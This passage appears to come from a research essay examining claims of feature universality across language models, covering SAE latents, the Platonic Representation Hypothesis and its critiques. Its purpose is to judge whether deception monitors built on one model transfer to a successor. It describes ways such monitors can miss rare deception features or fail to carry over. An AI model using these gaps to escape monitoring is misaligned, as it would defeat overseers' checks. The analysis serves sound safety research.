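A defender of transfer plans could reply that neurons are the microscopic parts and features are the large-scale behaviour. Two models would then have different neurons but the same features, which is what the plans need.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1% of neurons in Pythia-160M recurred after retraining, whereas Wang and colleagues found that SAE latents from the same model matched fairly well. The two studies used different criteria, but features seem to survive retraining much better than neurons.

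It is unclear which features the reply applies to. Large-scale descriptions in physics usually need only a few quantities, while a dictionary has thousands or millions of latents. Larger SAEs also split latents, as happened with base64, and Greenspan and colleagues compare this to looking at a physical system at finer resolution. If they are right, the researcher partly chooses the level at which latents appear by choosing the SAE's size.

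Greenspan and colleagues also write that if universality held, small changes to the data, starting point or architecture within a fixed family of models should not wildly change which features are important or how they rank. Many individual latents fail to recur even when only the SAE's seed changes, which is a milder test. If features do recur reliably at some level, it is probably coarser than single latents.

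Rare features are a further problem. Researchers choose which behaviour to preserve, and that choice determines which details count as negligible. Greenspan and colleagues stress that a feature can matter for one kind of behaviour and not for another. If the chosen behaviour is average next-token prediction, a summary could drop a rare deception feature and still pass. Even if the reply were right about common features, it would not cover the ones safety plans most need.

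### How the wording has changed

Lan and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They later renamed it *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents the work as a measurement instead of a discovery. Some of the caution in the text predates the new title. In a revision under the old title, they had already described the shared features as "weakly universal" and warned that different SAEs do not consistently learn the same ones.

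In an appendix, Lan and colleagues place their work closer to weak universality than to strong, and say they do not claim that models converge on universal features. They also leave open whether the unmatched parts of the dictionaries reflect real differences between models or the limits of SAEs.

The conclusion is less careful, suggesting that some groups of features "may be universally encoded across varied LLM architectures". The study compared different models only within the same family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). The appendix makes this scope clear, but a reader who saw only the first title and the conclusion would overestimate what the experiments covered.

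Other researchers use the word differently. Gurnee and colleagues apply it to neurons that recur across training runs of the same model, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* applies it to a dictionary shared by several vision models. Both uses are clear in context, but a plan that cites all of this work as evidence for universality combines findings about different objects, matched in different ways.

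### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest claim of this kind has a different name, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images.

Part of their evidence came from a measure called *mutual nearest neighbours*, computed on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions:

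1. For each image, find the 10 other images that a vision model places closest to it.
2. For its caption, find the 10 other captions that a language model places closest.
3. Count how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists, divide by 10, and average over all the images.

Identical arrangements would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models scored higher.

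*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 images are too few. In a small collection, two models can agree on the nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, a vision model given a photograph of a car may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On average, the models' lists of 10 nearest neighbours went from sharing more than one entry to sharing less than a tenth of one.

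Adding candidates makes the test harder, so some fall in scores might be expected for any two models. But scores stayed stable for pairs of text models and pairs of image models. Agreement between text and image models also stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its score levels off for recent models.

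This result is not direct evidence against most of these plans, because they transfer tools between language models, where agreement held up. But it does show that a coarse match guarantees little. Suppose there are 1,000 texts on 100 topics, and each topic has five honest texts and five deceptive ones. Models A and B both place texts on the same topic closest together, so comparing nine nearest neighbours per text gives a perfect score of 1. Within a topic, however, A groups the texts by honesty and B groups them by something unrelated. With four neighbours per text, the score drops to about 0.44, the value expected by chance within a topic. Someone who saw only the first score could not tell that B does not group texts by honesty.

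Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways similarity scores can rise without any real similarity. For many scores, the value expected by chance grows as the models get wider relative to the number of samples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer models 144 chances of a lucky score and two 60-layer models 3,600.

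To correct for this, they shuffle the samples so that each text in one model is paired with the wrong text in the other, and recompute the score many times. If the real score does not exceed a threshold set by the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise, the real score is rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Researchers who report the highest score among many layer pairs also have to take the highest score among those pairs for each shuffle.

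This correction largely removed the convergence that earlier studies had found with global measures. Representations still matched in which samples were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues doubt even that, because comparing ten neighbours among about 1,000 samples is a coarse test.

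*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates two readings of the original hypothesis. The modest reading is that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. The ambitious reading is that we can infer a single underlying reality from that convergence, which the paper argues is not yet justified. A transfer plan only needs one feature, or one set of features, to be usable on one new model, so it doesn't require either reading in full.

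Among the dictionary papers, Puri and colleagues build Atlas-Alignment on the universality hypothesis, while Ognev and colleagues present it in SharedSAE only as background. This difference doesn't affect either paper's measurements, but it matters when a reader wants to extend the results to an untested model. A reader who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to expect a map fitted to that model to work, while one who treats it as background has to test the map first.

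Koepke and colleagues come closest to documenting that the universality hypothesis gets overstated. They write that people usually cite it in its "broad, appealing form" without the conditions of the original experiment, and they give five papers as examples. Five examples don't show how common this is, but they are a reason to check which version of the hypothesis a plan relies on.

### Replacing the word with the measurement

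A reviewer can test whether the word is doing the persuading by deleting it and writing in its place which models researchers compared, what counted as a match, and what the baseline scored. Take this sentence from an imaginary plan:

> Because features are universal across language models, the deception features we labelled on our current model will let us monitor its successor.

With Lan and colleagues' results in place of the word, it becomes:

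> Between 10% and 30% of latent pairs from two Gemma models passed a filter for shared top tokens. At one pair of middle layers, the directions of the pairs that passed could be aligned with a score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. So the deception features we labelled on our current model will let us monitor its successor.

The evidence comes from two models from one developer, and the filter removed at least 70% of the pairs. The score measures how well whole groups of directions line up, so it doesn't show whether a particular latent for deception has a counterpart in the other model.

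Numbers can also lend false authority, so the choice of baseline needs care. Lan and colleagues' own comparisons put the 0.70 in several different lights:

| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of latents from the two Gemma 2 models | 0.009 |
| Two SAEs on Pythia-70m with different seeds, average over matching layers | 0.376 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.84 |
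| Two SAEs on a one-layer story model with different seeds, after filtering | 0.94 |

The 0.70 is striking compared with random pairs, but compared with 0.94 it suggests that changing the model lowers the score a fair amount. The 0.376 is oddly low, since two SAEs on one model should match better than SAEs on two different models. Lan and colleagues trained those Pythia SAEs on only 100 million tokens and think the SAEs captured features poorly. A seed baseline for the Gemma models themselves is missing.

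A weaker claim would repair the sentence in the imaginary plan: the labelled features will suggest where to look in the successor, and the team will test each candidate there. This claim requires only that some features recur, which the measured results support.

Other sentences change little after the replacement. "Harm features are universal between a base model and its fine-tunes, so we will reuse our probe" becomes a statement about Tsatsos's four base models. Probes from those models lost almost no AUROC on the chat and distilled versions, and they clearly beat a text-only classifier on one of two test sets. That is still a good reason to try the old probe on the next fine-tune, but it doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

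Researchers could use the same pairs of sentences to run the missing survey. They could give one group of reviewers the plan with the word "universality" and another group the plan with the measurement, then ask each reviewer how likely the monitor is to work. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much confidence the word adds.
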